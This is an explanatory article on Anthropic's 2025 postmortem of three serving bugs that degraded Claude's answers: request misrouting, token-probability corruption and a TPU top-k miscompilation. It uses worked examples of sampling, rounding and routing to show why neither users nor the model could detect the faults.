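# Anthropic's 2025 postmortem on Claude's quality drop, and why Claude could not report the faults itself

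## How Claude is served, and what went wrong in summer 2025

Claude is a family of large language models from the American company Anthropic. In August and early September 2025, some of its answers got worse. The decline affected Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3, though many people who used these models saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. One of these bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

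All three bugs were serving faults, meaning errors in the machines and software that run a model. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two interfered with the choice of the next word. None of them changed the model's weights, the numbers set in training that store what the model has learned. On Anthropic's account, then, Sonnet 4 had the same weights when it gave bad answers in late August as when it gave good ones in July. Whether Claude could have reported such a fault depends on how much of the serving system is visible to it, and finding that out requires following a request from the user's message to the answer.

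### From message to answer

When someone asks Claude a follow-up question about a piece of code, the app sends the whole conversation up to that point along with the question. It has to do this with every request because Anthropic's interface for developers is "stateless", as described in Anthropic's *Messages examples*. The request can also include a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer writes and the user usually does not see. A load balancer, which is software that spreads incoming requests over many servers, picks a server and passes the text on to it.

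The server first splits the text into tokens, the units of text that a model takes in and puts out. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, and Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average for Claude at roughly 3.5 English characters. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, including both the conversation so far and the answer in progress. The standard window in 2025 held 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Anthropic estimates that this is about 500 pages. Customers could also use Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens.

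Next the server runs the tokens through the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. This takes a very large number of calculations, mostly multiplication and addition. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the text. Claude models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more, and the system has to combine their results.

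The calculation produces a next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the longer text through the weights again to get the next one. This loop repeats until the model produces a token that ends its turn or the answer reaches a length limit. In one of Anthropic's examples, the answer is 309 tokens long, so the loop ran about 309 times. Each new token depends on all the tokens already in the text, including any that a fault put there.

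### How the server draws a token

Three settings adjust the draw. In this example, the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and only four tokens can come next. The first column of numbers gives the distribution the model computed, and the other columns show how each setting changes it.

| Next token | As computed (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 | Top-k = 2 | Top-p = 0.9 |
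|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| pot | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| sink | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the shape of the distribution. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so "cup" goes from 0.60 to 0.36 and "mug" from 0.25 to 0.0625, and after rescaling "cup" has a much bigger lead. At temperature 0 the server takes the most likely token every time. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock, where the temperature for Claude runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1, according to AWS's *Request and Response*.

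Top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, so with k at 2 it keeps "cup" and "mug". Top-p adds up the probabilities, starting with the most likely token, and stops when the total reaches p. With p at 0.9, "cup" and "mug" total only 0.85, so top-p also keeps "pot" but drops "sink". The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. AWS's *Influence response generation with inference parameters* works through a similar example.

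Anthropic typically sets top-p at 0.99 or 0.999. In the tea example, a threshold of 0.99 would remove nothing, since it takes all four tokens to reach it. But a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them would be nonsense at any given point. If these together held 1% of the probability at every step, an answer of 309 tokens would include about three of them. Cutting off the last 1% prevents this, provided the probabilities are right and the software correctly identifies the most likely tokens. Two of the three faults of August 2025 each broke one of these conditions.

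### The same weights on different machines

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, both designed for machine learning, and NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Anthropic says it does this for capacity and geographic reach. Each platform needs its own configuration, optimisations and compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic aims to give users answers of the same quality on every platform, and it holds the different versions to what it calls "strict equivalence standards". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customer experience.

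Anthropic has kept to this approach. Anthropic (2026) named the same three platforms in April of that year, and a more recent public filing adds AMD GPUs. According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, the company describes its computing capacity in the filing as a single pool, with software that sends work to the chips that suit it best.

Even without a bug, the same weights can give different answers on different machines because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1008 to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters, and different chips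 and programs add in different orders. The number format matters too. bf16 uses 16 bits per number and fp32 uses 32, so 1.00012 becomes exactly 1 in bf16, while fp32 preserves the difference. Claude's serving software on TPUs used both formats in 2025.

The effect on text can be large. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with four small open models, each run in twelve set-ups that differed only in the type of NVIDIA GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). The temperature was 0, so in theory each model should have produced identical text in all twelve. For one question, the model in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the server picked a different word and the two answers diverged from there.

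For one of the models, which writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied across the twelve set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bf16 and did not vary at all in fp32. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was about 1 point, so the 9-point figure is partly due to the contest's small number of problems. The models were also much smaller than Claude, so the percentages should not be applied to it, but the cause is still relevant because Anthropic also computed next-token probabilities in bf16.

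Two identical requests to the same kind of machine can also produce different outputs. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the parallel threads of a GPU, which may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, disputes that explanation. Its test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The result did change when the program processed one row of numbers by itself instead of together with 2,047 others. Thinking Machines concludes that the main cause is the batch size, which varies with the number of other people using the server and changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. This happens on TPUs as well as GPUs. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, both on its own service and through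 other cloud providers.

Rounding differences cause answers to vary without necessarily making them worse. This ordinary variation makes it harder to spot a serving fault, which does lower the quality of answers.

### What the user and the model can see

Users and developers can see almost none of this machinery. The Claude app shows the text of the answer. In Anthropic's examples, developers also receive an identifier, the model's name, the reason the answer ended and a token count, but nothing about which server or chip did the work. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides a field called system_fingerprint, which helps developers track changes on OpenAI's side. By 2026, according to Anthropic's *Messages*, developers could specify the geographic region for processing a request and whether to use priority capacity. They could not learn from either setting whether a TPU or a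 GPU had produced a given answer.

The model cannot see how it is being served either. Anthropic's developer reference describes the input as alternating user and assistant messages, containing text or images, plus an optional system prompt. Claude's earlier answers are included as assistant messages, but a developer can also insert answers Claude never gave. As Claude generates an answer, each new token is added to this text. The text does not include the chip type, server configuration, temperature or top-p threshold unless someone writes them into the instructions.

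### The three faults

Anthropic names each fault after what went wrong. The table gives the dates, models and platforms from its postmortem. "Claude API" is Anthropic's own service for developers. The postmortem also covers two outside platforms, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Dates (2025) | Models affected | Platforms affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error: requests went to servers set up for a longer context | From 5 August; fix on 4 September, complete by 16 September (Bedrock: 18 September) | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform; to a much smaller extent Bedrock and Vertex AI |
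| Output corruption: tokens that hardly ever fit got a high probability | 25 August to 2 September (Opus models: to 28 August) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API, on TPUs |
| Top-k miscompilation: the likeliest token could drop out of the draw | From 25 or 26 August; rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | Claude API, on TPUs |

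Some entries are less certain than others. Anthropic gives the starting date of the top-k miscompilation as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. *Model output quality* (2025), the status notices Anthropic posted during the investigation, dates the fault from 26 August to 5 September. It also lists Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 as affected, without reservation. By the time of the postmortem, Anthropic had confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5. It had found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

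Even the postmortem's firm claims are based on server records that only Anthropic and its cloud partners could check. If the postmortem is right, people who used Sonnet 4 through the Claude API in the last week of August were exposed to two faults at once, and possibly all three, while people who used Opus 4.1 through Bedrock that week were exposed to none.

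## Requests sent to servers set up for a longer context

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing to sell Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens, five times the usual limit. It launched on 12 August, according to Willison's blog entry *12th August 2025* (2025). Developers could load more than 75,000 lines of code in a single request, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). At first Anthropic offered this only to customers in its "Tier 4" or with custom usage limits. For prompts above 200,000 tokens it doubled the input price from $3 to $6 per million tokens.

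Anthropic ran the longer context window on separately configured servers, so the load balancer had to keep short and long requests apart. From 5 August, a week before the launch, the load balancer sent some short requests to the long-context servers. Anthropic says this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. It has not published the faulty routing logic, so outsiders cannot tell why these requests were misrouted and others were not.

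### From 0.8% to 16%

The share of misrouted requests stayed small for more than three weeks. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing that unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August, twenty times the earlier rate. Anthropic gives this peak but no average for the week after the change, so the total number of misrouted requests is unknown.

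Misrouting affected a much smaller share of requests from customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. On Amazon's Bedrock, it began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests between 27 August and 16 September.

The starting dates of the misrouting fit the launch of the longer context window. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 now processes up to one million tokens* lists Bedrock among the platforms that had it from the start, with Vertex AI to follow "soon", and Anthropic announced it for Vertex AI on 26 August. The misrouting began on Bedrock the day the longer window launched, and on Vertex AI the day after that announcement. This is what one would expect if the fault could occur only where there were long-context servers. The launch dates were public before the postmortem came out, so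 this is one of the few parts of Anthropic's account that an outsider can check.

Anthropic deployed corrected routing logic on 4 September and completed the rollout on every platform by 18 September. In a status notice on 9 September, it described the fault as over since 4 September, although by the postmortem's dates the rollout still had more than a week to run. Anthropic also said in the notice that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which is a fair description of most of August but not of 31 August.

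### Sticky routing

These percentages of requests are a poor guide to what any one person experienced, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once a server has answered a message, the load balancer is likely to send the next messages in that conversation to the same server. A service can route this way and still be stateless, though Kellogg, a blogger who went through the postmortem point by point, wondered whether the stickiness meant that Anthropic's was not. Each request still carries the whole conversation, so any server could answer it, even if the load balancer keeps choosing the same one.

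Anthropic does not give its reason for this preference. Such designs are often used for speed, because a server that has already processed the first 20,000 tokens of a conversation can keep the results in memory and compute only what is new. The preference normally benefits the user, but in August 2025 it tended to keep conversations on long-context servers after they had been sent there by mistake.

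Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Early comments on the site Hacker News show that the first version of this sentence referred to 30% of "Claude Code users". One reader objected that this would include people who had a subscription but never used the tool, and Anthropic then clarified that it had counted only people who made requests.

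At first sight 30% of users seems hard to reconcile with 0.8% of requests. But the chance of at least one misrouted message grows with the number of messages. Suppose for a moment that routing was not sticky and that every message had the same independent chance p of going astray. The chance that all n of a user's messages reach the right server is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one miss is:

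1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance p that a message is misrouted is 0.008, the chance of at least one misrouted message reaches 30% at 45 messages, since 1 − 0.992^45 is about 0.30. At the peak rate of 16%, two messages would give a 29% chance. Reaching 30% would take 198 messages at Bedrock's peak rate and at least 89,000 on Vertex AI.

Forty-five messages is not many for a programmer. Claude Code typically sends a new request each time the model has read a file or run a command, so one task can involve dozens. At the 0.8% rate, someone who sent 500 messages would have had a 98% chance of at least one being misrouted. If most Claude Code users were that active and each message had been routed independently, far more than 30% of users should have been affected.

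Sticky routing could explain the lower figure, because it concentrates the same number of misrouted messages in fewer conversations. But many people may also have tried the tool only briefly, and some may have used only Opus models, which this fault did not affect. The 30% figure is therefore not enough to determine how sticky the routing was.

A made-up example shows how much stickiness can matter. Suppose 1,000 users each have one conversation of 50 messages. In every row of the table, the load balancer misroutes 400 of the 50,000 messages, or 0.8%. The rows differ only in the chance that the message after a misrouted one also goes to the wrong server.

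| Chance that the next message is misrouted too | Users with at least one misrouted message | Average number of misrouted messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (no stickiness) | 331 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 46 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 8 | 50 |

Without stickiness, 331 of the 1,000 users get at least one bad message, and 270 of those get exactly one. With complete stickiness, the first message determines the server for the whole conversation, so 8 users spend theirs on the wrong server and the other 992 notice nothing. Anthropic says only that follow-ups were "likely" to go to the same server, so the real figures are somewhere between the top and bottom rows. The 90% in the middle row is only an illustration.

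Real users also start new conversations, and each new one could be sent to the wrong server. If routing had been completely sticky, the earlier formula would still hold, but n would be the number of conversations instead of messages. A user would then have needed 45 conversations for a 30% chance that at least one went to the wrong server.

The example bears on a dispute among readers of the postmortem. The Hacker News commenter extr found the 30% figure reassuring, because 70% of users were unaffected and a single degraded message was "basically nothing". That view would be reasonable if the top row described what happened, but it is much weaker if routing was strongly sticky, because a typical affected user would then have had a long run of misrouted messages, perhaps through an afternoon's work on one program. The commenter also wished that Anthropic had published the full distribution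 of misrouted messages per user, which would settle the matter. The postmortem gives only the share of users with at least one.

Sticky routing also helps explain the contradictory reports at the end of August. Two people could ask Sonnet 4 similar questions in the same hour, and one could get poor answers all evening while the other had no problems. Starting a new conversation might well have helped, but neither the user nor Claude could tell which server was handling the requests.

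### Why a longer window might harm short requests

Anthropic has not explained why a server set up for a million-token context would answer a short question worse. A plausible reason is how a model tracks word order.

A language model needs information about the position of each token. Without it, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would look like the same collection of words. Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which groups some of the numbers that represent a token into pairs and treats each pair as the hand of a clock. It turns each hand by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles indicates how far apart they are. Some hands turn quickly and register small distances, while others turn slowly and register large ones.

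This works up to the length of the texts the model was trained on. If those texts had at most 262,144 tokens, the training didn't include the angles that the slowest hands reach at position 1,000,000. The simplest remedy is to divide every position by a fixed factor. With a factor of 4, position 1,000,000 gets the angles that position 250,000 had during training.

This causes problems at small distances. Two words 8 positions apart now have the angles that words 2 positions apart had before, but the model's weights still reflect the old scale. A refined method called YaRN limits the damage by slowing the slow rotations further and leaving the fast ones mostly unchanged.

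Even so, Alibaba's Qwen team warns about the effect in its documentation for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open model from September 2025. It handles 262,144 tokens by default and about a million with YaRN at a factor of 4. According to Qwen, the main open-source programs for running models use "static" YaRN, which applies the same factor to inputs of any length, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". Qwen recommends turning YaRN on only for long inputs, and using a factor of 2 if a typical input has about 524,000 tokens.

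"Performance" here seems to mean quality, though it could mean speed. In *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, an earlier discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, someone who appears to be from the Qwen team writes that an older model's "shorter length accuracy may degrade" with a factor of 4. *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, vLLM's guide to running a later Qwen model on its serving program, advises leaving static YaRN off unless the operator serves long prompts.

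If Anthropic's long-context servers used a fixed factor of this kind, they would have applied it to every request, including a 300-token question sent there by mistake. The answer would come from the same weights and probably still be fluent, but the model would be working with slightly wrong distances between words. That fits a fault that made answers worse but not nonsensical.

Applying this to Claude is still conjecture, because Anthropic has not disclosed how Claude encodes positions or how the company extended the context window. Qwen's warnings are also cautious ("potentially", "may") and include no measurements, so they show that the problem can arise but not how large it would be. A server can avoid the problem with a "dynamic" version of the method, which stretches the scale only when the input is long enough to need it.

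Readers of the postmortem proposed other explanations. One, cyanf on Hacker News, suspected a memory-saving measure. While a model generates an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and for a million tokens these take up a lot of memory. An operator can compress the stored numbers, delete some of them, or let each token draw on only part of the earlier text (sparse attention). Compression could worsen the answer to a request of any length. Deletion is less likely to explain the fault, because a short conversation would not normally fill the store.

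Kellogg presumed instead that the long-context servers ran a model with different training. This guess would have the largest consequences if true, because misrouted requests would then have used different weights, and the fault would not have been in the serving alone. The evidence leans slightly against it. Anthropic sold both context windows under the name Sonnet 4 and describes the servers as "configured" for the longer one, without mentioning a second model. Willison also quotes a March 2024 announcement which said that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, though Anthropic initially offered only 200,000. But none of this rules out extra training for the version of Sonnet 4 on the long-context servers.

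An experimenter could test the position-encoding explanation on an open model by asking it the same short questions with the factor set to 1 and then to 4. Only someone with access to the servers could run that comparison on Claude.

Anthropic has since made the 1M-token context window generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in March 2026 according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026). Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* says that a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000, and that Claude Code sessions with Opus 4.6 use the full window by default on several paid plans. Anthropic does not say whether short and long requests still go to separate servers. If they now share servers, Anthropic must have found a way to extend the window without much harm to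 short requests, or have accepted some loss. The announcement reports a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 on a test of long-context recall but gives no comparison for short prompts.

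## Two faults in producing the next token

The routing error determined which server answered a request. The other two faults arose later, when the server computed the probabilities for the next token and drew one. Both occurred only on the Claude API's TPU servers. The output corruption gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit, while the compiler fault could remove the best token from the draw.

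### High probabilities for the wrong tokens

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to these servers. An optimisation meant to speed them up then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic's example is the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" ("hello") in the middle of an answer to an English question.

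Top-p sampling does not help here, because it removes only low-probability tokens. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the fault gives the Thai greeting a probability of 0.50. The ordinary candidates share the other half, so "cup" falls from 0.60 to 0.30. With top-p at 0.99, the greeting is still a candidate, and the server picks it about half the time. Lowering the temperature usually makes answers more predictable, but here it makes the error more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the greeting's probability rises to about 0.70, and at 0 the server always picks it.

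Anthropic has published much less about this fault than about the compiler fault. It does not name the optimisation, explain what was wrong with the configuration or give an error rate. It says only that the errors were occasional and that "a small subset of users" might have seen something like the Thai greeting. If the fault corrupted, say, one token in 10,000, at least one bad token would appear in about 3% of 309-token answers and 39% of 5,000-token answers. At that rate, people who asked Claude for long programs would have seen the fault much more often than people who asked short questions.

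Anthropic identified the problem on 2 September and rolled back the change. The postmortem does not explain why the Opus models had already recovered five days earlier. An unrelated deployment may have replaced the faulty configuration for those models, but this is a guess.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Software can easily spot Thai characters in an English answer, because each script has its own range of character codes. But the same test would miss a misplaced bracket or an English word that makes no sense in its sentence. Anthropic's examples stand out, but the fault may also have produced errors that were harder to recognise.

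### The missing token of December 2024

The history of the compiler fault begins in December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The server should always choose that token at this setting, so the error was clear. Anthropic deployed a workaround but did not trace the cause until August 2025.

The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. Programmers often write TPU software in JAX, Google's numerical computing library, and a compiler called XLA translates it into instructions for the chip. Anthropic's software computed next-token probabilities in the 16-bit format, bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in the 32-bit format, fp32, so XLA can speed up a program by running some operations in fp32 even where the programmer specified bf16.

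A setting called xla_allow_excess_precision controls this behaviour. According to a comment in XLA's source code, reproduced on the site Rust Digger, the setting "allows xla to increase the output precision of floating point operations". It is on by default in the copy of XLA in Android's code repository. Extra precision is usually harmless, but it can cause errors when a program compares a rounded number with an unrounded one.

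bf16 rounds coarsely because it has only 7 bits for the digits of a number. A precision tutorial for PyTorch, another machine-learning library, shows that the next bf16 number after 1 is 1.0078125 and that values in between round to one of the two. The steps are finer for smaller numbers. Just below 0.5 they are 1/512, or about 0.002, so bf16 can store 0.498047 and 0.5 but nothing between them. A probability of 0.4995 is closer to 0.5, so it rounds to 0.5.

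Suppose the server picks the most probable token in two steps. It first finds the highest probability and stores it in bf16. It then keeps every token whose probability is at least as high as the stored maximum, but the compiler has left these probabilities in fp32. Here is the result with invented numbers.

| Next token | Probability in fp32 | Probability in bf16 | Is the fp32 value at least 0.5? |
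|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.4995 | 0.5 | No |
| mug | 0.3000 | 0.3008 | No |
| pot | 0.2005 | 0.2002 | No |

The maximum of 0.5 came from "cup", but "cup" fails the test because its unrounded probability is 0.4995. If both steps had used the same format, "cup" would have passed.

Anthropic's real code probably did not use exactly this test. If it had, the server would have lost the top token whenever its probability rounded up, which is about half the time, but Anthropic describes the problem as occasional. Rounding could instead have created a false tie. If "cup" has a probability of 0.4996 and "mug" 0.4992, both become 0.5 in bf16. An operation in bf16 might then choose "mug" as the most probable token, while one in fp32 would choose "cup". Probabilities this close are uncommon, which fits an occasional fault better. Anthropic says only that the operations "didn't agree on which token had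 the highest probability", which could describe either case.

A change to Anthropic's code on 11 August 2025 included a short program that reproduced the mismatch and showed that XLA was behaving as the setting allowed. The December 2024 problem therefore arose because Anthropic's software relied on a rounding step that the compiler was allowed to leave out, not because of a compiler bug.

### The rewrite that exposed a compiler bug

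On 26 August, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that dealt with the precision mismatch and changed how the software handled probabilities at the top-p threshold. The engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem, so they removed the December workaround.

This exposed a different bug with a similar symptom in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. This time the compiler was at fault. According to Anthropic, the workaround had been accidentally hiding the bug. Anthropic does not say how, but both problems could make the most probable token disappear, so a patch for that symptom might well have covered both.

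The postmortem gives two dates for this deployment, 25 and 26 August. The second is more likely to be right, and it matches the earlier status notice. The postmortem's timeline traces the two faults to deployments "on August 25 and 26", and the postmortem dates the output corruption to 25 August throughout, which leaves 26 August for this deployment.

### How approximate top-k works

Each time a server draws a token, it has to find the most probable ones in a vocabulary of many thousands. Exact sorting is slow on a TPU because the chip is built mainly for matrix multiplication. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) lists a TPU v4's peak speed as 274 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication, but only 4.3 trillion for simpler operations such as comparing two numbers. The paper is about searching a database for the items most similar to a query, and it concludes that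 the chip could not select the best matches exactly without slowing the whole search.

They solved this by giving up some accuracy. The software divides the candidates into bins, keeps only the highest value in each, then sorts those values and returns the top k. If two of the true top k fall into the same bin, the software loses the lower one. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the software should pick the best three of 20 items divided into four bins. Two of those three are in the same bin, so it drops one and returns an item from outside the top three instead.

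More bins mean fewer collisions. Chern and colleagues measure accuracy as recall, the share of the true top k that the software finds. If there are L bins and each of the top k values lands in one at random, the chance that a given value has its bin to itself is:

((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1)

The software uses this as the expected recall and calculates how many bins it needs to reach a target. The default target is 95%, according to the JAX documentation. For k = 50, reaching that target takes at least 956 bins. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each bin would hold about 105 tokens, and the server would have to sort 956 tokens instead of 100,000.

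The formula is stricter than necessary because it counts both values in a collision as lost, even though the higher one is kept. Samaga and colleagues show that about half as many bins are enough for the same recall. With 956 bins, the software would miss an average of 1.3 of the 50 most probable tokens.

A token is missed only if a more probable token is in the same bin, so its chance of being missed depends on its rank.

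| Rank of the token | Chance that approximate top-k drops it (956 bins) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 5% |

When the operation works correctly, it always keeps the most probable token, because no other token can displace it. The tokens it is most likely to drop are near the bottom of the list, and the server would hardly ever have drawn those anyway. Anthropic therefore considered the approximation safe and accepted possible errors among the least probable tokens in exchange for a substantial gain in speed.

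The method therefore does not allow the top token to be missing. Anthropic calls the fault a miscompilation, meaning the compiler turned a program into instructions that did not do what the program specified. The operation sometimes returned "completely wrong results".

### Why the same prompt could work and then fail

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran just before or after approximate top-k, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

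The way compilers like XLA build programs probably explains much of this. As Samaga and colleagues describe, a compiler can combine several neighbouring operations into one, called a fusion, so that the chip does not have to write every intermediate result to memory. It can fuse the first stage of approximate top-k with the matrix multiplication before it. The same line of code can therefore compile to different instructions depending on the code around it. A debugging tool that displays an intermediate result can also change the instructions, because the chip then has to store a value that it would otherwise have used immediately.

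XLA also generally compiles programs for arrays of a fixed size, so a server handling 8 requests together may run different instructions from one handling 16. Two people with identical prompts could get different results just because the service was busier for one of them.

Anthropic sent Google's XLA engineers a short program that reproduced the bug but returned correct results on an ordinary computer processor (CPU). According to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.math.approx_max_k*, approximate top-k is "only optimized on TPU", so a CPU would not run the optimised TPU version. An engineer who tested the sampling code only on a CPU would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

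Roune, who led the software work on Google's TPUv3 chip, discusses the case in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*. He considers XLA very reliable but says that approximate top-k was a new operation that evidently had not been tested enough. "New" is debatable, since Chern and colleagues announced it for JAX and TensorFlow in 2022. Roune calls the fault an "intermittent correctness bug", in his view the worst kind, because the system reports no error and is wrong only some of the time. He distinguishes this from an AI mistake, where the software works properly but the model cannot find the right answer. In August 2025, the software could discard the most probable token even when the model had computed a sensible distribution.

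Approximate top-k allows one simple automated check, which is that the largest input must appear in the output, whatever the recall target. Running this check on one batch size would not be enough, because the bug could appear only on another. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* proposes a more general method, which generates tests from a description of what top-k should do. The company says it did not need Anthropic's example of the bug to produce the tests, but it developed this demonstration after the postmortem, when it already knew which operation to examine.

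Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, noticed that the compiler test in Anthropic's postmortem only prints its results. Someone has to read the output to spot the error, whereas an automated test would detect it and could stop a deployment. The published test may have been only a demonstration for Google's engineers, so it does not prove that Anthropic had no automated tests of its sampling code.

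### Drawing without the likeliest token

The harm from dropping the most probable token depends on how probable it was. The table below gives invented probabilities for two examples, the sentence about tea and a line of Python that needs a closing bracket. The last column shows the probabilities after the software has removed that token and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

| Text so far | Next token | As computed | Likeliest token missing |
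|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea into the | cup | 0.60 | 0 |
| | mug | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| | pot | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| | sink | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| print("hello" | ) | 0.98 | 0 |
| | , | 0.012 | 0.60 |
| | + | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| | ; | 0.002 | 0.10 |

In the tea sentence, the server usually draws "mug", and no reader would notice anything wrong. The chance of "sink" rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8, and drawing it changes the story but keeps the sentence grammatical.

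The fault does more harm to the code. The model gave the closing bracket a probability of 98%, and without it the server must choose among tokens with very low probabilities. The chance of picking the semicolon, which is a syntax error here, rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10. A comma would be less serious, because the model could close the bracket at the next step and the line would still run. The harm is greatest where only one token is right, as is often the case in code, names and numbers.

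Setting the temperature to 0 does not help, because the server then takes the most probable of the remaining tokens. It always writes "mug" in the first example and a comma in the second. Top-p may not help either. If the software adds up the original probabilities without rescaling them, the three remaining tokens in the code example total only 0.02, which is below a threshold of 0.99, so top-p would remove none of them. Anthropic has not described its software in enough detail to establish whether this happened.

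The output corruption and the compiler fault could thus produce similar errors in code, although the corruption added a bad token to the candidates and the compiler fault removed a good one. Thai characters in an English answer are a stronger sign of the corruption. When the compiler fault drops the top token, the replacement still comes from the model's distribution, and the next candidates in an English sentence are usually English too. But approximate top-k could return completely wrong results, so stranger replacements are also possible.

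### Which models had the compiler fault

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault only on Haiku 3.5, but also rolled back the new sampling code on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The evidence for Opus 3 is weak because it came from user reports, and no one can tell from a poor answer alone whether the server dropped a token or the model made a mistake.

Anthropic's failure to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 is likewise weak evidence that the model was unaffected. The bug depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, so a test would have had to recreate the conditions on the live servers quite closely. Anthropic still believes the fault could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests.

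### Exact top-k and the state of the compiler

The rollback restored the earlier code, but approximate top-k still contained the bug. Anthropic therefore switched to exact top-k, which finds the most probable tokens without bins. During the investigation, its engineers had discovered that exact top-k was faster than it used to be. They also moved some other operations to fp32 so that fewer comparisons would mix the two formats. Anthropic describes the loss of efficiency as minor.

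Measurements by Samaga and colleagues in 2025 show why Anthropic might earlier have avoided exact top-k. They used it on a TPUv5e chip to select the highest 2% of certain activations in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced them. The approximate version by Chern and colleagues took 9 times as long as the multiplication. But these figures come from a step inside the model during training, where the chip has to make a selection for every token in many layers. To draw the next token, a server needs only one selection from the vocabulary, after all the layers have finished. Exact top-k can therefore take much less time there, though Anthropic has published no timings.

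Switching from approximate to exact top-k can slightly change which tokens are eligible for sampling. Approximate top-k sometimes dropped improbable tokens even when it worked as intended, and exact top-k keeps them. Anthropic warns that the change may affect tokens near the top-p threshold, and that in rare cases developers may benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

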